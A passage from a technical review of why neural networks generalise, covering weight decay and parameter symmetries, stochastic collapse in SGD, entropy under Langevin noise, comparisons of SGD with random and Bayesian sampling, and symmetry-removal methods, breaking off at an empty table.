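With γ = 0.2, the two features end at 0.8 and 0. The weak feature never appears, because weight decay has turned its saddle at zero into a minimum.

A single weight with the penalty (γ/2)w² instead ends at w*/(1 + γ), so the two features end at about 0.83 and 0.083. Both shrink by the same proportion, and neither reaches zero at any finite γ. With two weights, the smallest value of u² + v² for a given product w = uv is 2|w|, so the minimum penalty for representing w is γ|w|. This is the lasso penalty, which statisticians use to set weak coefficients to exactly zero.

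Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, extends the argument to every reflection symmetry. Any setting of the weights splits into a symmetric part and a perpendicular part of size s that breaks the symmetry, so

‖θ‖² = ‖θ_sym‖² + s².

Removing the second part always lowers the penalty. It may raise the data loss, but by an amount that doesn't depend on γ, so for large enough γ the symmetric setting has the lower total. Moving the weights a small distance s away from the symmetric state lowers the data loss by (c/2)s² and raises the penalty by (γ/2)s². Both changes are quadratic in s, so the state becomes stable in that direction once γ exceeds c. If the curvature of the data loss is bounded below, every minimum of the total is symmetric once γ is large enough.

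The effect of the penalty depends on which reflections the symmetry contains:

- Rescaling by any non-zero factor includes reversing the signs of both sets of weights. Strong weight decay then sets both to zero and makes the network sparse.
- Rotation of a weight matrix includes reflections that reverse one direction. Weight decay removes directions, which lowers the matrix's rank.
- Permutation includes the swap of two neurons. Weight decay makes the neurons identical but need not switch them off.

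Ziyin illustrates the last case with the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²). For any positive γ, the loss is lowest when both weights equal 1/(2 + γ), which is never zero.

Strong weight decay also drives the weights of weak ReLU neurons to zero. The rescaling result does not cover these neurons directly, because their rescaling symmetry holds only for positive factors. But for a neuron with incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight v, the penalty (γ/2)(‖w‖² + v²) is at least γ‖w‖·|v|, so strong weight decay removes a weak neuron for the same reason that it removed the weak feature above.

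Ziyin trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, and compared how the neurons near the output responded to images. With weight decay, the neurons formed blocks whose members responded almost identically. Such blocks were rare without it. The permutation result predicts these similar responses, though they do not prove that the neurons' weights are identical.

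*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) studies the same tendency, under the name effective width collapse, in a much smaller problem. Its two-layer networks have 1,000 neurons and are trained on as few as two points, with weight decay and initial weights of about 0.001. The experiments also add Gaussian noise to the training steps. As this noise approaches zero, the trained function approaches one made of flat pieces. More noise makes the function smoother.

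In their 2025 paper, Ziyin and colleagues conjecture that weight decay limits the number of distinct neurons in a layer, however wide the layer is. Weight decay keeps the neurons within a bounded region, and neurons that come too close merge, so only a limited number fit. They prove a special case and report that two image transformers, with about 80 million and 300 million parameters, had similar degrees of symmetry in their attention layers. This similarity fits the conjecture but does not isolate weight decay as the cause.

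### Stochastic collapse

SGD cannot move the weights out of an exactly symmetric state, whichever mini-batch it draws. Near such a state, both the average gradient and the noise are proportional to the distance s from it, so each step multiplies s by a random factor instead of adding a random amount to it.

Suppose each SGD step multiplies the distance s by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so gradient descent on the full dataset would escape. But a typical SGD run has about as many steps of each kind, and each pair multiplies s by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 steps, the typical distance has fallen to about 0.5% of its starting value, while the average distance has grown about 130-fold because of a few runs that drew 1.5 unusually often.

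Ziyin gives the general condition for SGD to collapse into a symmetric state. Each step multiplies the displacement s from that state by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss on one mini-batch in the symmetry-breaking direction. SGD collapses when the average of ln|1 − ηh| over mini-batches is negative. Weight decay makes collapse easier by raising every h.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, derive a similar condition by approximating SGD with a continuous random process. In one dimension, with the symmetric state at θ = 0, the state attracts SGD if

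L″(0) > −½D″(0),

where L″(0) is the curvature of the training loss. D measures the strength of the noise and equals η/(2B) times the variance of the gradient across training examples, where B is the batch size. If L″(0) is negative, training without noise would leave the state. With enough noise, SGD settles there anyway. Their illustration is the loss (θ² − 1)²/4, which has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0. When the noise is ζθ and ζ exceeds √2, every run ends at the maximum.

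The noise therefore competes with the signal in the data. Chen and colleagues work this out for a two-layer linear network that learns from noisy examples, assuming uncorrelated inputs, balanced starting weights that line up with the features in the data, and noise with a matching structure. Each feature then evolves separately. The network never learns a feature of strength w* if

w* < ηζ²/2,

where ζ is the size of the gradient noise. Noise acts here much as weight decay does. Averaging their equation over its long-run distribution shows that a stronger feature fluctuates around w* − ηζ²/2. If ηζ²/2 = 0.2, the features of strength 1 and 0.1 end at 0.8 on average and at 0, the same values as with γ = 0.2.

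Unlike weight decay, the noise falls when the learning rate does, which may explain why a long period at a high learning rate can help. In the same example, the logarithm of the weak feature's size falls by about 0.2 per unit of time, so after 100 units the feature is e²⁰, or about 500 million, times smaller. If the learning rate then drops to a tenth, the feature starts to grow again, but it needs about 125 units to regain its original size, and each unit now takes ten times as many steps. Training may well end before the feature reappears. If weak features are mostly noise in the training data, the network generalises better without them.

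Chen and colleagues tested for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU's extra rescaling symmetry could have created further symmetric states. They counted a neuron as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than about 10%. After training, many layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons dropped sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, as expected if collapse removes spare capacity.

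They then varied how long the networks trained at a learning rate of 0.1 before it dropped to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, yet dropping the rate later gave higher final test accuracy, averaged over eight runs. Networks trained for longer at the high rate also had fewer independent neurons when it dropped. This matches the prediction, but training longer at a high learning rate changes other things too, so the experiment does not show that collapse caused the improvement.

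Changing the batch size shifted the number of independent neurons in complicated ways, which fits the theory less well. The noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so smaller batches should strengthen collapse just as higher learning rates do. The theory also describes a continuous approximation to SGD, and its condition is sufficient but not necessary in more than one dimension. The approximation does preserve the symmetric states. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) extends the theory to the temporary behaviour of networks near nested symmetric states, and it also relies on this when it tests the approximation with ordinary SGD.

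Mini-batches can also slow escape by rarely including the inputs that distinguish two similar neurons. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) considers two neurons that are close together but not identical, and bounds the time SGD needs to separate them in terms of how often it samples such inputs. If one input in 100,000 distinguishes the neurons and each mini-batch has 100 examples, SGD samples such an input only about once in 1,000 steps. Gradient flow averages over all inputs at every moment, so it can predict a much faster escape.

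### Entropy under idealised noise

SGD noise is hard to analyse because its size and direction depend on the weights. Portilheiro and colleagues replace it with Langevin noise, which is equally strong in every direction and at all weights. This noise does not shrink near a symmetric state, so it cannot cause stochastic collapse. Any remaining bias towards symmetric states must come from the loss, the weight decay and the volume of weight space that each function occupies.

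With temperature T, which sets the strength of the noise, and weight decay (γ/2)‖θ‖², the weights eventually follow the distribution

p(θ) ∝ exp(−[L(θ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖²] / T).

This distribution is the Bayesian posterior for a Gaussian prior, with the loss scaled by 1/T. The probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight settings in its fibre. Without weight decay there may be no such distribution, because the weights can drift forever along an unbounded fibre such as uv = 1. Portilheiro and colleagues therefore keep the weight decay γ positive and study the limit as it approaches zero.

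The result depends on the order in which T and γ go to zero. If T goes to zero first, the weights settle at the lowest-penalty setting for each function. For f(x) = uvx the penalty is again γ|w|, and for a product of two matrices it is γ times the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank. If T stays fixed while γ goes to zero, the penalty no longer matters, and functions differ only in their loss and in how quickly the volumes of their fibres grow. The logarithm of a fibre's relative volume is the function's entropy.

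For f(x) = uvx, the entropy is the same for every function. Weight decay cuts the fibre off where one of the weights becomes too large, leaving a length of about ln(T/γ) + ln(1/|w|). The second term favours small products, but it becomes negligible as the first grows. When γ/T = 0.01, the fibre of w = 0.1 has about 1.5 times the volume of the fibre of w = 1. When γ/T = 10⁻⁶, the ratio is about 1.17, and it tends to 1 as γ/T goes to 0. Diagonal networks of any width and depth likewise have no bias when volume is measured in the products of their weights. For these networks, Portilheiro and colleagues also prove that training without weight decay approaches the same distribution, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow, with the remaining error shrinking as 1/√(ln t).

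Under Langevin noise, entropy draws linear networks of the form f(x) = UVᵀx, with square matrices, towards nearly singular products W = UVᵀ, which almost erase at least one direction. In the 2 × 2 case, the relative volume of a matrix W is the average of 1/‖Wq‖ over all unit vectors q. This is 1 for the identity matrix and about 3.8 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01. In simulations with 4 × 4 matrices and no weight decay, the smallest singular values drifted towards zero even though the target was the identity matrix. The simulations also support the conjecture that linear networks behave the same with vanishing weight decay as with none.

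Whether there is a bias can also depend on how one measures volume. In a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, each neuron has a direction and a strength r, and the entropy is flat in these coordinates. But when r is small, changing the direction hardly changes the function, so many settings give nearly the same function. If we measure volume by changes in the function, each neuron's density is proportional to |r|^(−(d−1)). With three inputs, a neuron of strength 0.1 has 100 times the density of a neuron of strength 1.

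In the most extreme result, which concerns deeper ReLU networks, Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the probability of the zero function approaches 1 as γ goes to zero at fixed temperature. They call this neural heat death. The theorem has three conditions. First, scaling all the weights must scale the output by a power of the same factor, as in a ReLU network without biases. Second, the loss must be bounded below and must grow without limit when any non-zero function is scaled up. Third, the set of weights that compute the zero function must have positive volume. Networks with at least two hidden layers and no biases meet the third condition, because a hidden layer after the first outputs zero when all its incoming weights are negative, and every later layer then outputs zero too.

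The proof depends on the size of typical weights, about √(T/γ). In a network with three layers of weights, dividing γ by 100 makes typical weights 10 times larger and typical outputs 1,000 times larger. As γ falls, almost every non-zero function misses its target by more, while a silenced network still outputs zero. Some weight settings still fit the data, but their volume grows much more slowly than that of the silenced settings.

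In a simulation with three hidden layers, two inputs and no weight decay, networks gradually lost their ability to respond, and the loss rose as this happened. Wide networks may need extremely weak weight decay for this to happen. In a layer of ten neurons that receives signals from ten others, the chance that a random draw makes all 100 weights negative is about 1 in 10³⁰.

Weight decay therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. In ordinary training, strong weight decay pushes weak neurons to zero, whereas under Langevin noise, removing weight decay lets the zero function dominate. SGD is unlikely to reproduce the second effect exactly. Its noise is uneven and fades near symmetric states, and Portilheiro and colleagues note that SGD tends to be drawn to particular points on a fibre, such as those with balanced weights, instead of exploring the whole fibre. They leave open what replaces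 their entropy when the noise comes from SGD.

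## Whether the architecture or the optimizer selects the simple function

Random weights tend to produce simple functions, but gradient training can also lead to low-capacity states through its own dynamics. If the architecture is mainly responsible for generalisation, most of the weight space that fits the data gives functions that generalise, and almost any method of finding such weights would do about equally well. If the optimiser is responsible, gradient descent must find weights that a random search would rarely find.

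To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimizer, researchers train many networks with SGD and compare them with networks whose weights are drawn at random from all those that fit the same training data. According to the volume hypothesis, weights that generalise well fill most of the volume of weights that fit the training data, so the random networks should generalise about as well as the trained ones. If the trained networks generalise better, the difference measures what SGD adds.

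### Comparing SGD with a Bayesian posterior

Drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit is a form of Bayesian inference. If P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, then every f that fits the training set S has posterior probability

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The data rule out some functions but leave the odds between the others unchanged, so the bias of random weights towards simple functions carries over.

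Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this posterior with P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD reaches f from random starting weights. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped each run after the first epoch with no training errors and identified the function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions. They trained a million networks and counted how often each function came up. Because randomly drawn weights would almost never fit all 10,000 training images, they sampled the posterior using the Gaussian approximation for infinitely wide networks.

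The same functions dominated the SGD runs and the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method, and the two methods' probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two methods for convolutional and recurrent networks, for several other optimisers, and for film reviews.

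Their explanation, which they present as heuristic, is that different functions fill enormously different volumes of weight space. The starting weights from which SGD reaches a function form that function's basin of attraction. A function that fills many orders of magnitude more weight space than another probably also has a larger basin, whatever the details of the optimiser.

On this account, SGD and the posterior should agree less when the volumes differ less, and they did agree less when 20% of the training labels were randomised. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior, but for only 24.3% of the SGD runs. SGD often ended at functions that the posterior almost never produced, and it generalised worse as a result, with a test error of 13.4% compared with 5.8% for the posterior.

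The optimiser's settings also affected test error. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They use P(f) to explain why networks with more parameters than data points generalise at all, and treat how tuning improves a network that already generalises as a separate question.

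The comparison in the main experiment is less direct than it looks because the experiment treated the labels as numerical targets of −1 and 1. The posterior therefore favoured networks whose outputs were close to those targets, although a network needs only the right sign to classify an image correctly. When Mingard and colleagues used a posterior that required only correct labels, the correlation was still strong but less exact, possibly because this version needs a further approximation.

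### Drawing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis after experiments on networks of ordinary width. They first showed that bad solutions exist by using a "poisoned" loss to train small networks that fit 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. Ordinary SGD did not lead to such solutions. They then trained networks with several methods that use no gradients. The simplest is guess-and-check, which draws all the weights uniformly at random and repeats until a draw classifies every training example correctly. They found that generalisation did not depend strongly on the optimiser.

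Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute much of this result to SGD's starting weights. They collected 2,000 networks with each method, using LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check's accuracy hardly changed.

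Large weights produce large outputs, so SGD nearly stops as soon as the labels are right. Let z be the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the output for the other class. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope has magnitude about e^(−z) when z is large. At z = 20, that is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because of ReLU's rescaling property.

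Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted the training data, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So in this experiment, the networks that generalise best occupy only a small part of the weight space that fits the training data.

A second disagreement is about whether guess-and-check improves as networks become wider. Scaling up the weights can lower the loss without changing any predicted label, so Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by a measure of the weights' size and compared networks with similar normalised losses. They found that guess-and-check improved with width. Peleg and Hein instead normalised by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, and found that it got worse with width. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

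By that measure, wider networks improved SGD but left guess-and-check mostly unchanged. The probability that a random network fits the data also stayed about the same. As width increased, SGD found solutions with larger margins, meaning the training images lay further from the boundary between the classes. Extra layers made guess-and-check worse and did not help SGD. Peleg and Hein conclude that width helps because of SGD and depth hurts because of the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is harmful when data is plentiful.

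The guess-and-check experiments used at most 32 training images because the method becomes too slow with more. Labels chosen by coin flips match all 32 labels in a two-class set about once in 4 billion attempts. With ten classes and 600 examples, random labels match about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts.

### Estimating volumes that are too small to sample

Statistical physics has methods for measuring the volume of states that random sampling would never reach. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) applied one of them to a small fully connected network that learned to classify points on spirals. Among networks with no training errors, those in the largest volumes had very high test accuracy.

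Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this approach to four tasks using molecular dynamics. They treated the weights as positions of particles and the training loss as the particles' energy, then simulated how the particles move to estimate the entropy (the logarithm of the volume) at each combination of training loss and test performance.

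At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume generally matched or outperformed those found by SGD. Pakman and colleagues note that in one example this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the journal version, reports that the advantage is greater in narrower networks.

These results support the volume hypothesis, whereas those of Peleg and Hein count against it. Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of training data explains the difference, and tested this with networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Such a network has a finite number of weight settings, so volume can be measured by counting them. A network with 75,958 weights has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings, or about 10²²⁸⁶⁶. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. If the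 training set has D images, the volume hypothesis concerns the values of Q that maximize g(D, Q).

The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, estimates g without listing the settings. It takes a random walk through weight space. At each step it proposes flipping the signs of a few weights, which would change the accuracies from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′), and accepts the change with probability

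min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)).

Suppose a million settings give one pair of accuracies and ten give another. An unweighted walk would spend 100,000 times as long at the first pair, but a walk with this acceptance rule spends equal time at both.

Since g is unknown, the algorithm starts with an estimate of 1 everywhere. After each step it multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, initially e ≈ 2.718, which makes the walk less likely to return there. The walk visits pairs with many settings more often at first, so their estimates grow faster. Once the visits are spread almost evenly, the algorithm replaces f with its square root, resets the visit counts and continues with finer corrections. Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln f had fallen from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷.

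To save time, they considered only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range ten percentage points wide around the peak. They divided this range among four or six walkers, which sometimes exchanged settings where their sections overlapped. The longest calculation still took 645 hours.

### How the gap changed with more data

The base network had one convolutional layer with six filters and a fully connected hidden layer of 64 neurons. The deeper network had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights. The wider one had 128 hidden neurons and 151,862 weights. Pakman and colleagues trained each on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes.

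Gradient training used BinaryConnect, which updates a real-valued copy of each weight and uses the copy's sign in the network. Each step used either a mini-batch (SGD) or the full training set (GD). The table gives test accuracies in percent. The "random" column gives the accuracy at which g(D, Q) peaks, where almost all random networks that fit the data would lie.

| Dataset | Network | Training images | Random | GD | SGD | SGD minus random |
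|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 27.4 |
| MNIST | Base | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 11.7 |
| MNIST | Base | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 30 | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 16.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 300 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 6.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 600 | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 27.1 |
| MNIST | Wider | 300 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 14.9 |
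| MNIST | Wider | 600 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 24.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 7.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 30 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 300 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 | 6.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 600 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 6.8 |
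| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 30 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 25.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 300 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 14.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 600 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 11.7 |

SGD's advantage over random sampling fell sharply between 30 and 300 images in all six cases. Between 300 and 600 images, it fell in three cases and rose slightly in the other three, although the SGD results often varied by several points between runs. Random sampling never caught up. The advantage doesn't seem to come from mini-batch noise, because full-batch GD did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

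The peaks in g(D, Q) became narrower as the training set grew, so random networks that fit the data became more alike in test accuracy. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) similarly argues that solutions that fit a small dataset but generalise only moderately well can fill the largest volume in that dataset's loss landscape. Adding data changes the landscape, including which solutions have large volumes.

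### How far dataset size reconciles the findings

On MNIST with 30 training images, the base network's random accuracy was 18.5 points above chance, compared with 45.9 points for SGD. With 600 images, the figures were 65.0 and 71.7. By this measure, the architecture accounts for less than half of SGD's success with 30 images and about nine tenths with 600. This trend agrees with the earlier Bayesian comparison, in which the probabilities under SGD and the posterior matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. It also fits the poor performance of guess-and-check with 16 images.

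The trend is less clear if one compares the number of errors instead of accuracy. The largest possible gap in percentage points shrinks as accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the base network made 1.7 times as many test errors under random sampling as under full-batch GD with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

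Dataset size does not fully explain the results of Yang and colleagues either. Pakman and colleagues place those experiments in the high-sample regime, but in their own experiments SGD still beat random sampling by 6.7 to 11.7 points with 600 images. Yang and colleagues found that high-volume networks generally did better than SGD. A gap that shrinks with more data could explain why random sampling would match SGD, but not why it would overtake it, so something else may differ between the two sets of experiments.

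One possible explanation is that the studies define "fitting the data" differently. Guess-and-check and the binary-network counts require only correct labels. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss. This condition can be stricter because it also requires confident outputs, so it may exclude many networks that only just classify the training images correctly. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that such small-margin networks generalise worse. The numerical targets in the main Bayesian experiment also exclude many of them. If this explanation is right, the volume hypothesis could hold among low-loss networks but fail when all networks with no training errors are counted. None of these studies compared the two conditions on the same continuous-weight network and dataset.

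Another difference is that binary weights are always −1 or 1, never zero. A network therefore cannot switch off a neuron by setting its outgoing weights to zero, though two identical neurons with opposite outgoing weights still cancel. These networks also lack the ReLU rescaling symmetry. Pakman and colleagues chose them to make counting possible, and do not present them as models of large-scale training. Peleg and Hein likewise note that the Gaussian approximation behind the Bayesian comparison requires infinite width, so it does not directly apply to practical networks.

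The studies also disagree about architecture. Pakman and colleagues found that random accuracy rose with width in five of six comparisons and that depth had mixed effects. Peleg and Hein found that width had little effect and depth was harmful. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, where the model represents a matrix as a product of others.

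A simple calculation suggests why width can hurt in that setting. Each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum of many terms, and as the width grows, the entries behave increasingly like independent Gaussian numbers. Knowing some of them then doesn't help predict the rest. Image classifiers don't have this problem because even an infinitely wide network gives similar images correlated outputs. The effect of width on random networks therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

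### Volume as a consequence of simplicity bias

Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis does not compete with simplicity bias but follows from it. They draw on analyses of guess-and-check that Berchenko, and Buzaglo and colleagues, published in 2024. If a random draw gives the target function with probability p, guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, because it stops at the target if it has not already stopped at another function that fits. It therefore behaves as if it were choosing from a class of about 1/p functions. Putting |H| = 1/p into the classical bound gives

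error ≤ (ln(1/p) − ln δ) / m

for m training examples and a failure probability of δ. If p = 2⁻³⁰ and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 2.5% with 1,000 examples. It is too loose to be useful with 30. Simplicity bias gives simple targets a relatively large p, so networks that random sampling finds should generalise well on such targets once there are enough data.

They also object that volume is tautological or poorly defined as a basic explanation. Suppose a network learns a two-class rule from half of all possible inputs, and a second rule gives the same labels on those inputs but the opposite labels on the rest. Both rules produce the same training set, so the same weights fit it and fill the same volume, but every network that generalises well under the first rule generalises badly under the second. Whether good solutions fill most of the volume therefore depends on the target, while P(f) is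 fixed before anyone chooses a target.

This objection is sound, but simplicity bias explains good generalisation only when the target is suitably simple. The volume hypothesis is also a stronger, quantitative claim, and it can fail in a network that has a simplicity bias. If the bias is weak, most networks that fit a small training set may still do so by luck. With 16 training images, random LeNets did far better than chance, but SGD beat them by about 13 points.

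Networks that fill a larger volume of weight space are not always simpler by every measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared high-volume networks on modular arithmetic with networks trained by AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the high-volume networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. But the high-volume networks were less simple as measured by effective rank, which was higher in their attention and fully connected layers both before and after they memorised the noise. Weight decay may account for part of the difference in rank, since it tends to lower the rank of trained networks.

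## What happens when symmetries are removed

*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) suggests that weight-space symmetries may favour simple solutions, because they create low-capacity states where training can settle. If that is how networks generalise, a network without symmetries should overfit more. Researchers have removed symmetries from the training objective, so that symmetric states no longer trap gradient descent, and from the architecture, so that neurons are no longer interchangeable.

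### A fixed random offset

Ziyin and colleagues call their method syre, short for "symmetry removal". Before training, they draw a small random offset for every weight from a Gaussian distribution, and then keep the offsets fixed. The network computes its output with the weights θ + θ₀, where θ₀ is the vector of offsets, but weight decay acts only on θ:

L(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖².

If φ = θ + θ₀ stands for the weights the network uses, the objective becomes L(φ) + γ‖φ − θ₀‖². Syre therefore pulls each weight towards its own small random number, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero.

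Take two identical neurons. The loss L still gives them equal gradients, but the penalty pulls them towards different points, so the first gradient step separates them. For a reflection symmetry with projection P, the part of the gradient that breaks the symmetry at a symmetric state is

−2γPθ₀,

which is non-zero with probability one.

The method needs both the offset and the weight decay. Without weight decay (γ = 0), the expression above vanishes, so the offset only moves the symmetric state to a different value of θ, and gradient descent stays trapped there. Without the offset, a reflection changes neither the loss nor the penalty, and weight decay favours the symmetric state. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, using both almost surely removes every reflection symmetry from the objective if the original loss had only countably many.

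A continuous symmetry such as rotation contains uncountably many reflections, and a single offset may not break them all. Suppose the loss depends only on the length of a vector of three weights. The penalty singles out the direction of θ₀, but reversing any direction perpendicular to θ₀ changes neither the loss nor the penalty. Giving each weight a slightly different, randomly drawn strength of weight decay fixes this. A reflection then preserves the penalty only if it flips the signs of individual weights. This leaves finitely many reflections, which the offset can break. Ziyin and colleagues used the same strength for all weights in their experiments because they found the offset sufficient for most tasks.

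Any non-zero offset satisfies the theorem, but a small one can leave the network close to a symmetric state. In the earlier example, the network f(x) = uvx with the penalty (γ/2)(u² + v²) and γ = 0.2, features of strength 1 and 0.1 ended at 0.8 and 0. If both weights in each pair have an offset of 0.01 and training starts from u = v = 0, where ordinary gradient descent would never move, the strong feature reaches half its final strength after about 7 units of time and ends at 0.802. The weak feature ends at about 0.0004, so it still has almost no effect on the network's output. With an offset of 0.1, it ends at about 0.025, a quarter of its true strength.

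Syre also leaves the parameter-function map unchanged. Swapping two neurons in φ still gives the same function, and only the penalty differs between the two settings. Each function also occupies the same volume of weight space as before. Experiments with Syre can therefore test whether symmetric states matter for training, but not whether degenerate settings give simple functions more volume.

### Two asymmetric architectures

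Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) change the network itself in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. Their W-asymmetric network holds some of each neuron's incoming weights at fixed random values and trains the rest. Each neuron has its fixed weights in different positions, so two neurons can no longer be swapped. The proof that this removes permutation symmetries covers only fixed weights of zero. In practice, they found that the fixed weights had to be large, for example with a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights.

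Their σ-asymmetric network changes the activation function instead. If z is the vector of signals entering a layer's neurons, the layer outputs

z ⊙ η(Fz),

where F is a fixed random matrix, η(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Each neuron's output now depends on its neighbours' signals through F, so reordering or rescaling the neurons generally changes the function.

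Removing symmetries this way need not reduce expressivity. Lim and colleagues prove that wide enough W-asymmetric networks with four layers can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, if the number of fixed weights per neuron grows slowly enough with width. The proof uses the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z to reproduce an ordinary two-layer network inside the asymmetric one. They point out that the four-layer network must then have at least as many symmetries as the two-layer network it reproduces, so the architecture removes only some symmetries.

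### Collapse in practice

Ziyin and colleagues tested syre mainly on tasks where networks tend to collapse. In the MNIST experiment where some neurons started out identical, syre let the trapped networks escape, and the final loss no longer depended on how many neurons were initially distinct.

They also trained four-layer networks on MNIST with stronger weight decay or with the images multiplied by a small factor, which makes every feature weaker relative to the weight decay. Ordinary networks lost rank and accuracy, and syre prevented much of this loss. However, the rank counts every direction in which the neurons' outputs vary by more than a tiny threshold. Syre raised the smallest variations by an amount proportional to the offset, so a direction can count towards the rank even if the network hardly uses it. Even a faint signal can help a classifier, because its answer depends only on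 which output is largest.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses each image into a set of latent variables, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. A penalty of strength β pulls the latent variables towards a fixed distribution. If β is too large, the latent variables stop carrying information about the image, a failure called posterior collapse. Ziyin and colleagues trained such a model on Fashion-MNIST with 200 latent variables. Their text says collapse begins at β = 10, but a figure caption says β = 5. When they applied syre with weight decay to the encoder, the rank of its output rose and the reconstructions improved.

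The example images come from a model with γ = 1,000. Weight decay that strong would hold the encoder's weights very close to the random offsets. The encoder may therefore have learned little and output a random mixture of the pixels, which still carries more information than the output of a collapsed encoder.

The most informative numbers come from self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. In SimCLR, a standard method, the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. The loss depends only on inner products between outputs, so rotating all the outputs together leaves it unchanged. Zhao and colleagues class this rotation as a symmetry of the loss rather than of the network's function, because it changes that function.

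SimCLR networks end in a small projection head, which practitioners usually discard after training because the layer before it gives better features. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-100 and measured how well a linear classifier performed on the features before and after the head. They give the offsets in units of 1/√d, the usual size of initial weights in a layer of width d.

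| Layers with syre | Offset | Directions with almost no variation | Accuracy before the head | Accuracy after the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
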